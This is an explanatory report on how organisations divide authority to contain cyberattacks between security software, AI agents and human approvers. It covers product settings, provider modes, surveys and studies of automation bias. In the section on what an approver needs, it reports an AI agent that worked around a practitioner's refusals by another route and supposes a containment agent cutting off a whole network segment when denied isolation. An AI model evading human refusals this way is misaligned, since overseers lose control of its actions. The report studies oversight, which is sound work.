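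As a narrower option, the hospital's software can immediately stop the gateway from sending new drug libraries and block all its connections except those that carry orders, records and alarms. This ends the probing of other machines. The intruder could still tamper with an order, but the nurse confirms each dose on the pump before it starts. A clinical engineer and the senior nurse on duty can then decide whether to isolate the gateway completely.

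| | Payment server | Infusion-pump gateway |
|---|---|---|
| First automatic action | Isolate the server and switch to the standby | Freeze drug libraries and block unneeded connections |
| Action that needs approval | Isolating the standby too | Isolating the gateway completely |
| Who approves it | The manager on call for payments | A clinical engineer and the senior nurse on duty |
| What has to happen first | Check whether the standby is clean | Tell the wards to program pumps by hand and watch for alarms |
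| Who reconnects it | Security staff, with an independent review afterwards | A clinical engineer, after a pharmacist has checked the drug library |

The approvers in the table are sensible choices, but the law does not require them. DORA would make the bank's board responsible for the bank's arrangement, and the hospital's contingency plan would have to cover work without the gateway.

At the hospital, the call for approval not only helps catch false alarms but also warns the wards that the gateway is about to be isolated, which makes even a correct isolation safer. The bank needs a warning less because its standby takes over without help from customers. Software could message every ward in a second, but someone still has to confirm that a nurse has read the message. The hospital should decide before any alert whether the software will isolate the gateway or leave it connected if no one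 answers within ten minutes.

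## How organisations divide the authority to contain

Two hospitals under the same law can follow opposite practices. One may let its software disconnect any computer at any hour, while the other requires the IT director's consent each time. The law usually leaves this choice to the hospital. It depends on who owns the system, who is awake, how well staff know their equipment and who is blamed for an outage, though sometimes nobody has changed the default setting.

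### Why practice differs under the same law

Security teams rarely own the systems they protect. A bank's payments department runs the payment server and is responsible if it stops, so the security team needs that department's agreement to contain an attack on it, given in advance or during the attack. *SoK* (2026), a review that classifies the influences on incident response, notes that responders typically weigh technical considerations and overlook the effect on the business, which gives owners good reason to want a say.

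Industrial sites often divide ownership among engineers, IT staff and security staff. A practitioner who visited factories, substations and ports for SANS, a security training company, found that incidents and exercises often stalled because staff did not know who led containment or who could isolate a control system. At such sites, the approval delay includes the time staff spend finding out whom to ask.

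Night cover also matters, because staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time people once the employer allows for holidays and sickness. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. It found that 18% of the SOCs had fewer than five full-time analysts. The median time before an analyst picked up an alert was 23 minutes, and the median investigation took about 45 minutes. Those times cover alerts of every severity, and staff presumably react faster to ransomware. Even so, a team that slow has a stronger reason to let software act than a bank with ten analysts on shift.

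Software can exempt a critical server from automatic isolation only if someone has listed that server as critical. In a survey of 444 security staff, SANS (2026) found that only 45% of SOCs even partly monitored equipment such as OT and connected devices. Dragos (2025), which sells OT monitoring, reports that half of organisations invested in asset inventory and visibility that year. Managers with a poor inventory may forbid automatic isolation everywhere because any machine might be vital, or allow it everywhere because they know of no reason not to.

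Blame has a similar effect. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations about large language models. One analyst, who worked in an organisation's own SOC, thought delay was riskier than error, since an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another, who worked for a managed service, considered automated actions too risky. Their different employers may explain part of the disagreement, because a provider that locks the wrong account has to explain itself to a customer. A security chief in the study asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. If an organisation doesn't settle that question, each of them has a reason to wait for someone else's approval.

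Insurance can encourage or discourage early containment. Cyber policies commonly pay for lost income only after a waiting period of several hours, so the organisation bears the cost of briefly isolating a system by mistake. Some policies cover a shutdown the organisation orders to limit an attack, but may require the insurer's consent first. Others cover only an outage the attacker causes. A manager who hasn't read the policy may delay containment to avoid a loss the insurer would have paid, or wrongly assume a loss is covered.

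### How a policy becomes a setting

Software follows its settings, even when they differ from the written policy. In Microsoft's Defender, a widely used security product, an administrator sorts devices into groups and chooses one of five automation levels for each group. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* explains how Defender handles suspicious files at each level.

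| Level | What the software does by itself | What waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Acts on whatever it judges malicious | Nothing |
| Semi, core folders | Acts on files outside the operating system's folders | Files in the operating system's folders |
| Semi, non-temporary folders | Acts on files in temporary folders | All other files |
| Semi, all folders | Investigates | Every action on a file |
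| No automated response | Nothing | Nothing, because the software proposes no action |

The software treats a request for approval as rejected if nobody answers it within seven days. When an attack spreads in minutes, an unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal long before the seven days are up.

Microsoft's default depends on when the customer signed up. It is full automation for organisations that joined on or after 16 August 2020 and have not defined device groups, and approval for all folders for those that joined earlier. Two hospitals that bought the product a month apart could therefore have had opposite practices without either having discussed it. An employee posting as israelcohen (2021) later announced in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* that older customers who had opted into previews of new features would also change from approval to full automation.

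Microsoft recommends full automation to everyone and reports that customers using it had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower levels of automation. Outsiders can't check this figure. It also compares customers who chose different settings, and it doesn't show how often the software removed something harmless.

The approval levels do not cover every kind of containment. Defender's automatic attack disruption can cut off a whole device or disable an account when several signals together point to an attack in progress. Microsoft states that the "Semi" levels let this function act without manual approval. To exempt a group of devices, the administrator must choose "no automated response". A hospital that sets its servers to "require approval for all folders" could easily tell its board, wrongly, that a person approves every containment action.

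Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exempt user accounts, groups of devices and IP addresses. Only a security administrator, or someone with higher privileges, can make these changes, so a clinical engineer who knows that a server feeds the ventilator alarms has to persuade an administrator to exempt it. Exempting a group of devices also stops the software from investigating them automatically, so the most sensitive machines lose some protection. A customer who wants to opt out of attack disruption altogether must open a support case and explain why.

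On-call staff need to know these settings too. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a paper by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, about an incident in spring 2025. An employee had typed a password into a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. Analysts did not realise their own software had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership.

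Enriquez then built a test network with 18 accounts and imitated an attacker using many of them. Defender disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's, which left nobody able to manage the network. This was one small laboratory network, and Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. The result is still a good reason to keep an emergency administrator account on the exclusion list, with a strong password in a safe, although an attacker who steals that account will escape automatic containment.

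### What a provider may do to a customer's machine

An MDR customer has to settle the same questions with another company. Sophos offers three modes, which Sophos' *MDR threat response* sets out:

- Collaborate: the provider investigates and recommends, but needs written authorisation before it takes any response action.
- Authorize: the provider contains the attack and then tells the customer what it did.
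- Notify Only: the provider reports what it sees and cannot contain anything.

Collaborate mode has an option for unanswered calls, which may matter more to a hospital at night than the choice of mode. If the customer selects it, Sophos may proceed as in Authorize mode when it has phoned all the customer's named contacts and none has acknowledged the problem. Otherwise, Sophos still needs written permission.

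Customers can also turn off the provider's remote access to a group of sensitive devices. But Sophos lists remote access and isolation as separate actions, so turning off remote access may not prevent the provider from isolating those devices.

A provider also needs criteria for when to act. Trend Micro isolates a machine when its confidentiality, integrity or availability is at risk, or when an attacker has already compromised it. Its examples are stolen credentials, unusual data transfers, ransomware and contact with an attacker's server. It disables an account only when there is clear evidence that someone is using the account for abuse or spam. The customer can set response actions to automatic or manual approval.

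Trend Micro's criterion for isolation is broad, since almost any serious alert implies some risk to a machine. It depends on the evidence of an attack and not on what the machine does, so an analyst following it would isolate a drug-chart server as readily as a receptionist's laptop unless the hospital had required manual approval.

Customers may not remember all the containment powers they have given a provider. When the provider Huntress made isolation generally available, it enrolled every account that had not opted out during the trial, according to its *Enable host isolation*. Customers can still exempt single machines or whole organisations. By default, Arctic Wolf installs the software needed for containment on Windows machines that run its monitoring program, so that it can contain a machine during an incident or when the customer asks.

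Exclusion lists can fail because of small technical details. Rapid7's *Prepare your Exclude Lists* tells customers of one service to send an adviser the names of critical machines and users in lowercase. Customers may list as many as they like, but the program reads only the latest 1,000 entries on each list. If a hospital listed 1,150 machines, the 150 it entered first would not be excluded, and those are probably the ones it considered most important. Rapid7 offers a test in which the adviser isolates and reconnects sample machines and checks that the exclusions work.

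### How many organisations let software act alone

Surveys agree that most organisations keep a person in the loop for AI, but they differ widely on how many make exceptions.

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) is the largest of these surveys. Kohgadai's survey covered actions by level of risk. SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates* describes a third survey, on trust. SANS also ran a survey on AI in security. Swimlane, which sells software for automating security work, gives a figure from it for automated response in *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey*.

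| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace, October–November 2025 | 1,540 in 14 countries | Darktrace, which sells automated defence | 14% let AI act independently, 70% require approval, 13% let AI only recommend |
| Kohgadai, August 2026 | 250 | Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs | 30% automate low-risk actions and 13% medium-risk ones too; in 44% AI recommends and a person acts; 13% limit AI to triage |
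| SecurityInfoWatch, 2026 | 1,350 | Arctic Wolf, an MDR provider | 53% trust AI with narrow actions such as blocking an address |
| Swimlane, on the SANS AI survey, 2026 | Not given in Swimlane's account | Not given in Swimlane's account | 39% have adopted automated incident response |

Prophet Security's figures imply that 43% of respondents let AI carry out some actions by itself, three times Darktrace's 14%. Differences in survey wording probably explain much of the gap. Darktrace offered "AI can act independently" as its highest level of autonomy, whereas Prophet Security counted even low-risk actions, which might include closing a false alert. Neither figure measures how many organisations let software isolate a server.

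Kohgadai also does not say whether the autonomy figures cover all 250 of Prophet Security's respondents or only the 100 (40%) who already used AI in their SOC. If they cover only those 100, the 13% figure represents 13 people.

In Darktrace's survey, 18% of security chiefs said AI could act independently, but only 9% of threat analysts did. Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate what their organisations have deployed. Because analysts work with the tools every day, they probably know better, though they made up less than a tenth of the sample.

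Arctic Wolf's 53% measures trust, so it may overstate use, because people may trust a tool without having switched it on. Swimlane reports that 63% of respondents found significant shortcomings in AI's ability to detect or respond to threats, and concludes that only 37% trust AI. This understates trust, because someone can find fault with a tool and still rely on it for small tasks.

All four surveys asked about AI, so they may miss much of the automatic containment that already happens. Respondents may not think of an antivirus program that quarantines a file as AI, and some may not know their Defender settings. The true share of organisations where software contains at least some threats without approval is therefore likely to be well above 14%.

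The published results don't break automatic containment down by sector, so they can't confirm the common belief that banks automate more than hospitals. The sponsors publish percentages without the individual answers, so outsiders can't recalculate them. Thurner and colleagues, who are university and institute researchers, interviewed practitioners and give more of the reasoning, but their sample of 25 volunteers, mostly from western Europe, can't be used to estimate a percentage either. Most of the practitioners wanted models to assist with decisions rather than make them. An exception was the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, who had already automated part of the response to logins from two places too far apart for someone to have travelled between them in the time.

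### Four organisations compared

In the next table, "documented" means that a product manual, a provider's terms or a study describes the arrangement. "Illustrative" means that the arrangement is plausible, but no source reports it for that kind of organisation.

| Organisation | Who may isolate what without asking | Who must agree to more | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank with its own SOC | Software isolates office computers (documented as a product setting); analysts on shift isolate ordinary servers (illustrative) | The payments manager on call, before anyone isolates the last working payment server (illustrative) | The request passes to a deputy after five minutes and to the head of the SOC after ten (illustrative) |
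| Hospital with an MDR provider | Nobody at the provider; it only investigates and recommends (documented, Collaborate mode) | A hospital contact, in writing (documented), who first calls clinical engineering about medical devices (illustrative) | The provider acts if the hospital has ticked the box; otherwise it still needs permission (documented) |
| Grid operator | The SOC isolates office computers and can cut the link to the control network (illustrative) | The certified operator on duty, for anything inside the control network (illustrative) | Control equipment stays connected while the SOC keeps watching it (illustrative) |
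| Small water utility | Nobody has written authority (illustrative) | Staff call the company that maintains the controls (documented for industrial sites in Croatia) | The pumps stay connected, or staff run them by hand (illustrative) |

The bank can require approval to contain its last payment server because it has several people to ask. *Advanced security automations*, AWS's guidance for its cloud customers, includes questions about whether approval requests go to more than one person and whether they are escalated after a missed deadline. A bank that relies on one approver has a single point of failure, even if its SOC is large.

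The outcome for the hospital depends on whether its phone list is current. If two of its three contacts have left, the provider may reach nobody. If the hospital has ticked the box that allows isolation in that case, the provider may isolate a server that the third contact would have kept online. If the box is unticked, the ransomware keeps spreading while the provider waits. The hospital could tick the box once it has arranged and tested separate protection for its medical devices.

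The grid operator normally has somebody in the control room all night, but that person may be dealing with the disturbance the attack has caused. Leaving the equipment connected is the safer default there, for the same reason as at the chemical works.

The water utility has the least choice over who can contain an attack. *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026) reports three focus groups with Croatian companies that install and maintain industrial controls. Customers usually call these installers first when something goes wrong. The installers' priority is to get the system running again, typically from a backup, and they seldom investigate the cause in depth. Their contracts typically don't define security duties, and most participants considered the owner responsible after handover. An installer may therefore know how to isolate a controller but have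 neither the duty nor the clear authority to do it. Restoring from a backup also doesn't close the route the attacker used.

### Requirements that regulators did not impose

Staff often cite the law as the reason for an approval step, but they disagree on what it says. One European practitioner whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed was convinced that there were no regulations "at all", while another, also working under EU law, called regulations "showstoppers", especially for automation with language models. Interviewees in the United States were much less worried about legal limits.

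Sector rules leave most of these steps to management at the four organisations in the table. The bank's requirement to call the payments manager and the hospital's requirement to call clinical engineering are normally internal rules. Regulation gives the grid operator's certified staff a role, but a company that makes them approve the isolation of every office laptop has added its own requirement.

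Small water utilities may have hardly any legal requirements governing containment. In the United States, a 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and prepare an emergency response plan that covers cyber security. The law does not specify who must approve containment, and smaller systems are exempt.

Staff can mistake an organisation's own rule for a regulator's. Suppose a bank's procedures require a manager to approve every isolation. An auditor who finds that software isolated a laptop without approval will report a breach of procedure, and staff will remember that "the auditors" object to automatic isolation. The auditor was only holding the bank to its own procedures, which the bank could have changed. Contracts that promise customers notice before any disconnection can have the same effect.

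Regulation may improve how organisations respond, even where it leaves them the choice. Christopher (2025), in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, reports that industrial sites under mandatory rules had about as many incidents as other sites but roughly 50% fewer financial losses and safety impacts. Regulated sites may be larger and better funded, so the rules may not account for the whole difference.

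For each approval step, a bank can record, beside the setting that enforces it, which clause of a law, contract or internal policy requires the step. Its managers can then see which steps they are free to change.

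## Whether human approval catches mistakes

Once an organisation knows which approval steps it is free to drop, it must decide which to keep. Under the earlier decision rule, a step is worth the delay only if approvers refuse some requests and most of those refusals are correct.

### What an approver needs

Approvers need enough time to check each request. At 2:00 a.m., an analyst may be able to spend ten minutes checking a request to isolate a hospital's file server. But when ransomware spreads, requests arrive in batches, and the rest wait while she checks the first.

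Approvers also need to know what the action will do. If a prompt gives only a server's name and a command, the approver may not know that the server holds a hospital's drug charts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of harm involving AI agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects.

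A 2015 experiment with simulated alerts, summarised in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), found that general expertise helped people detect attacks but that knowing the particular network helped them more. An outside provider's night analyst usually has only the general expertise. Even local staff may struggle to explain their decisions. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a study in which 12 SOC employees assessed real alarms from their own SOC. They decided correctly in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification, which makes it hard for a colleague to check an approval afterwards.

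An analyst who must wake a manager for permission to refuse a containment action is only relaying the request. The manager is the real approver and has seen none of the evidence.

Finally, the analyst needs a real option to refuse. An analyst whose only choices are to isolate the server or do nothing while files disappear will probably isolate it. A written recommendation from the software can also shift blame onto an analyst who refuses it, making refusal the riskier choice for their career. Even when the analyst does refuse, the agent may work around the refusal. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several of an AI agent's requests, and the agent carried on by another route. Similarly, a containment agent denied permission to isolate a server could cut off the server's network segment instead.

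### Automation bias in other fields

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by approving an unwarranted isolation. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. An approval step can prevent only the first kind, since nobody asks the approver about an attack the software missed.

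Most of the evidence comes from outside security. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had volunteers watch instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. They missed more of the events it failed to flag than those without it, and they followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. In a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attribute such errors to how people divide their attention.

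That explanation should hold in a SOC, where an analyst under attack has several tasks at once, but the error rates may differ. An aid in a cockpit is right nearly all the time, while security software raises many false alarms, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often make people stop using an aid. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), which tested people working with a language model on security tasks, some participants gave up a correct answer for a confident wrong one, and others ignored correct advice because it sounded hesitant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. A hospital therefore can't apply an error rate from aviation to its own analysts.

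### Experiments with wrong recommendations

The most relevant experiment is reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged whether 25 emails reported by Microsoft employees were malicious. One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group of 52 worked without them. The third group received the emails in the agent's order but did not know about the agent. Bono had prepared wrong verdicts for two of the 25 emails, labeling one malicious email benign and one benign email malicious.

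| The AI's verdict | Analysts who saw it and agreed | Control group analysts who reached the same verdict unaided |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

A request to isolate a machine resembles a "malicious" verdict on an email. The AI's "malicious" verdicts had little effect on the analysts, and the six-point differences could be due to chance. Bono concludes that the analysts were not rubber-stamping these verdicts. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones, because people without the AI were also poor at recognising those emails as harmless. If analysts handled containment requests the same way, s in the earlier decision rule would be about 0.46 and r about 0.12.

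The AI did much more harm when it wrongly called a malicious email harmless, which raised the share of analysts who missed the attack from 17% to 46%. Bono proposes letting the agent close the emails it classifies as harmless, since reviewing them takes time and catches little. That makes sense if the agent rarely misses an attack, but it also means that no analyst would review the attacks it does miss.

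The percentages are rough because the planted errors came from a pool of only 15 emails. Analysts also earned four points for spotting a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, which encouraged them to call doubtful emails malicious. They had no local knowledge of Microsoft, and their mistakes could not cut a hospital ward off from its drug charts. Microsoft employs Bono and sells the agent.

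A second experiment varied what the approver saw. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an AI agent, such as sending a file. Each made 12 decisions, and half of the actions broke an instruction the user had given earlier. With a plain prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of these unsafe actions. With the best interface, which showed the original instruction and the combined effect of the agent's steps, they approved 24.2%. That interface also increased the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and reduced approvals of legitimate actions from 91.7% to 85.8%.

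Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain log with the same facts as the best interface reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the remaining difference between the two could be chance. The volunteers weren't security staff and they weren't approving containment actions, so the percentages probably won't carry over to containment. The difference between the prompts is more likely to carry over, because an analyst who can't see what depends on a server has the same problem as a volunteer who can't see what is in a file.

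### Forty requests an hour

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers about 115 million alerts collected from one working SOC for 2018 to 2022. The SOC's records for 2002 to 2022 contain 227 reports of true attacks. The periods differ, so the figures don't give an exact ratio, but an analyst there could have worked for months without seeing a real attack.

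People get less useful practice at spotting attacks when real ones are rare. In a 2012 experiment, one group trained on simulated alarms that were 52% real and another on alarms that were 12% real. When both groups then judged a set that was 32% real, the group trained on 52% caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* compared people who faced 50% false alarms with people who faced 86%. The second group took 40% longer, and their "attack" verdicts were correct 47% less often. Much of that drop is the base-rate effect that Axelsson described. Both groups recognised about the same share of the true alarms.

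A separate problem is that a high volume of requests causes delays, even if the approver never makes a mistake. Suppose that during an attack the hospital's software sends one analyst 40 requests an hour and she needs three minutes for each. Every hour she answers 20 requests and the other 20 join a queue. A request that arrives one hour into the attack waits another hour, and one that arrives after four hours waits four. After about half an hour, each new request waits longer than the average breakout time of 29 minutes.

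If the software drops requests after 30 minutes, about half of them will eventually expire unread, however dangerous the attack. To keep up, a single analyst would have 90 seconds for each request and would have to approve some without a full review. Two analysts are barely enough, because requests come in bursts and both analysts would have to work without a pause. With three analysts, which few hospitals have on duty at night, the average wait would be about 80 seconds, according to a standard queueing formula that assumes random arrivals and widely varying review times.

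The three minutes are invented. The table repeats the calculation with measured times.

| Time per request | Where the time comes from | Work arriving each hour at 40 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds | Plain prompt, Hossain and colleagues | 11 minutes |
| 33 seconds | Best interface, Hossain and colleagues | 22 minutes |
| 57 seconds | One email without AI, Bono | 38 minutes |
| 3 minutes | The example | 2 hours |
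| 45 minutes | Median investigation in Prophet Security's survey | 30 hours |

One person can keep up with 40 requests an hour by deciding each one in 16 seconds, but at that speed Hossain's volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe actions. Investigating each request properly would require 30 people.

Even without an attack, approvers may gradually stop checking. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that when a language model usually works, staff "skip the review, because it's easier", and then skip it again, until the model is making decisions without anyone having noticed the change. The practitioners in that study rated over-reliance as the most serious of the five AI risks they discussed, and a few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. *Let the Agent Do It?* attributes repeated approval to habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, as well as to trust,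 so a long record of approvals is poor evidence that staff trust a tool.

An organisation can reduce analysts' workload by improving its detection rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) finds that rules cause much more work when they repeat the same alert or don't distinguish a successful attack from a failed one, and that a SOC can correct this without detecting fewer attacks. Practitioners disagree about how much false alarms matter. Those interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not consider them a primary problem, and complained more about managers whose priorities differed from their analysts'.

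### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined whether human oversight works. He surveyed 41 policies on algorithms in courts, policing, welfare and other public services. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some require that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" oversight.

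Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies ask. A token reviewer is enough to satisfy the first kind of policy. Where officials have discretion, they often use it badly. Police in London believed matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants. Explanations are meant to make oversight meaningful, but they can increase people's trust in a wrong answer. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to check.

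Green also concludes that an agency that would not let a flawed algorithm decide alone will adopt it if a person signs off on each decision. The sign-off makes the algorithm acceptable without improving it. When someone is harmed, the blame falls on the official who signed rather than on the vendor and the managers who chose the system. Green writes that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He wants agencies to justify each system in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it.

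His evidence about human judgement applies only partly to containment. A judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have stayed out of trouble, but a hospital SOC that isolates the wrong server will hear from the wards within minutes and can learn from the mistake. His argument about blame applies better. Suppose a hospital buys software that gets one in five isolations wrong, and its director accepts this because an analyst approves every request. If a wrong isolation causes harm, an inquiry can blame the analyst who approved it, even though the analyst had only 90 seconds to decide.

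Microsoft's "digital escorts" show how approval can become a formality. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, drawing on ProPublica's 2025 reporting, recounts that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems. Pentagon rules restricted foreigners' access, so American escorts entered the engineers' changes for them. The escorts had the authority to refuse a change, but they had less technical skill than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering, so they could not reliably tell when to refuse. No AI was involved, but an analyst who approves an AI agent's firewall changes without understanding them is in the same position.

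In late 2013, security software at the American retailer Target detected malware that criminals had installed to steal customers' card details. Bloomberg Businessweek reported the following year that the software could have deleted the malware automatically, but that Target's team had turned this function off. Monitoring staff in Bangalore passed the alert to the security team in Minneapolis. Target later said that the team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up. The criminals took about 40 million card numbers. Automatic deletion might not have removed every copy of the malware, but the team made the wrong decision after receiving a correct alert, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026.

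### What people add

The best reply to Green is that people have knowledge of their organisation that the software lacks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) documents this in a large university's SOC. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts for 14 months and built an AI assistant that investigates alerts, drafts reports and recommends actions. In the final months, six other analysts used it on 108 real tickets.

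The analysts kept some or all of the assistant's text in 98 of the 108 reports, so they found it useful. But in 34 reports they deleted the action it had recommended and didn't replace it. They did this for 24 of the 40 alerts the assistant had labeled uncertain and 10 of the 30 it had labeled malicious. In two of those 10 cases, somebody had already taken the action.

Many of the uncertain alerts concerned a type of network tunnel that intruders use to get past a firewall. Students run their own devices on this network, and it is ordinary for them to set up such tunnels. The analysts knew this, but the information wasn't in any system the assistant could search. In another ticket, the assistant took a malware fingerprint from the alert's reference notes and reported it as though someone had found that malware on the computer. The analyst closed the ticket as harmless.

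This is good evidence that approvers can refuse for sound reasons, though nobody independently checked whether the 34 refusals were right. The conditions were also favourable. Managers had picked experienced analysts, who chose which tickets to give the assistant and typically had about ten minutes for each. The assistant was unofficial, which probably made the analysts more careful, and it could not isolate anything itself. The researchers saw no analyst add an action that the assistant had not recommended, so the study provides no evidence that analysts made up for attacks the assistant missed.

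Prevented outages seldom become public, so the most famous example of a person refusing to trust an automated alert comes from another field. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov had only minutes, but he had nearly everything else an approver needs. He had helped to develop procedures for the system and knew that it was new and unreliable. Ground radar showed nothing, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. However, the system could not launch anything by itself, and one man's good judgement is weak evidence of how often others would match it.

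Software can also lack information about how its own actions work. In the simulated network used for *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), an agent could block a machine from communicating with the rest of the network. The block also stopped the machine's alerts, so the agent could no longer monitor it. The researchers discovered this during testing and changed the action. Someone approving one block at a time at night could easily have missed the problem.

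Another reply is that somebody must answer for the outcome. A security chief told Thurner and colleagues that if a model's mistake let ransomware encrypt customers' files, the customers would not care about the technology: "They want accountability." But the person who is accountable doesn't have to approve each action. The Cipher Brief's contributor argues that when reviewers can't verify a machine's decision, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided what the machine may do. At the hospital, that would be the managers, who had weeks to consider the settings they chose.

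Better interfaces reduce these mistakes but don't eliminate them. Hossain's best interface more than halved unsafe approvals, but approvers still accepted nearly a quarter of unsafe requests. In the university SOC, analysts hardly used the assistant until it attached screenshots from the original sources, which let them check its claims without redoing its work. *Trusting the Tool* describes having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. This reduces over-reliance, but the approver then has to investigate every request from scratch, which lengthens the queue.

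Training is harder to assess, given Green's evidence that automation bias persists despite it. An organisation can at least test its own approvers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long they take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends occasionally sending them a harmless but wrong proposal that the system will block even if they approve it. The hospital could, for example, send its analysts a request to isolate a healthy server. If they nearly always approve such requests, the software is in effect acting alone, even if the policy requires human approval.

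## Approval given in advance

Someone who approves an isolation during an incident can see the alert but has little time to judge it, while a manager who writes the rules in advance has plenty of time but can't foresee that particular alert. The main proposed compromise is the pre-authorised action, which the manager approves beforehand and the software later takes without further approval.

### Why defenders automate less than attackers

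On 21 September 2026 the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that organisational constraints hold defenders back more than technology does. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his reasoning. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as when an exploit works or malware contacts its owner, and automated tools handle such signals well. Defensive work often has no such signal, since a quiet night doesn't show whether a new firewall rule stopped anyone.

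Mistakes also affect attackers and defenders differently. A failed attack may have no consequences for the attacker, whereas defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch can take down the VPN that staff use to connect from home. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that disables the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same, except that they could call and berate someone over the botched defence.

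Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thinks this understates the attackers' constraints. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, he points out that an agent that scans the wrong target or leaves evidence can get the attacker arrested. He wants organisations to approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, provided each system has a clear owner and there is a tested way to undo each action. His employer could profit from more automation, but his conditions are strict.

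The NCSC's framework for finding such actions rates the risk of a defensive action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The next table applies these five factors to two actions at a hospital. The questions and answers are illustrative.

| Factor | Question the hospital might ask | Block one internet address for an hour | Isolate the drug-chart server |
|---|---|---|---|
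| Reach | How many people does the action affect? | Usually nobody | Every ward |
| Impact | What happens if the action is a mistake? | A website fails to load | Nurses lose the charts |
| Criticality | How much does the hospital depend on the system? | Little, unless a supplier uses the address | Heavily |
| Predictability | Do staff know everything the action will do? | Mostly | Only if they have mapped every program that uses the server |
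| Reversibility | How quickly can staff undo it? | In seconds | Minutes to reconnect, hours to enter the paper records |

Predictability is the hardest factor to establish, and Chismon wants research on it. According to ITPro, he suggests that AI could analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every way clients connect, or reverse-engineer a program to find every network call it could make. A hospital with that proof could block all other connections without fear of breaking something.

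Chismon recommends starting with tasks such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. The NCSC has a much larger plan for later, a national defence system called Cyber Shield. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes agents that each organisation would control and automatic blocking of known malicious domains across the country. Blocking one domain is a narrow action that a person can easily approve in advance, but a wrong entry on a national list would affect every participating organisation at once.

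### How SecODD defines a permission

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), the most detailed proposal for writing such permissions, applies a concept from the regulation of self-driving cars to software for containing cyberattacks. The concept is the operational design domain, which for a car is the set of conditions, such as road types, speeds and weather, in which it may drive itself.

An organisation that uses their framework declares a permitted domain with four dimensions: assets (A), times (T), the sensitivity of the data (D) and permitted actions (P). In symbols,

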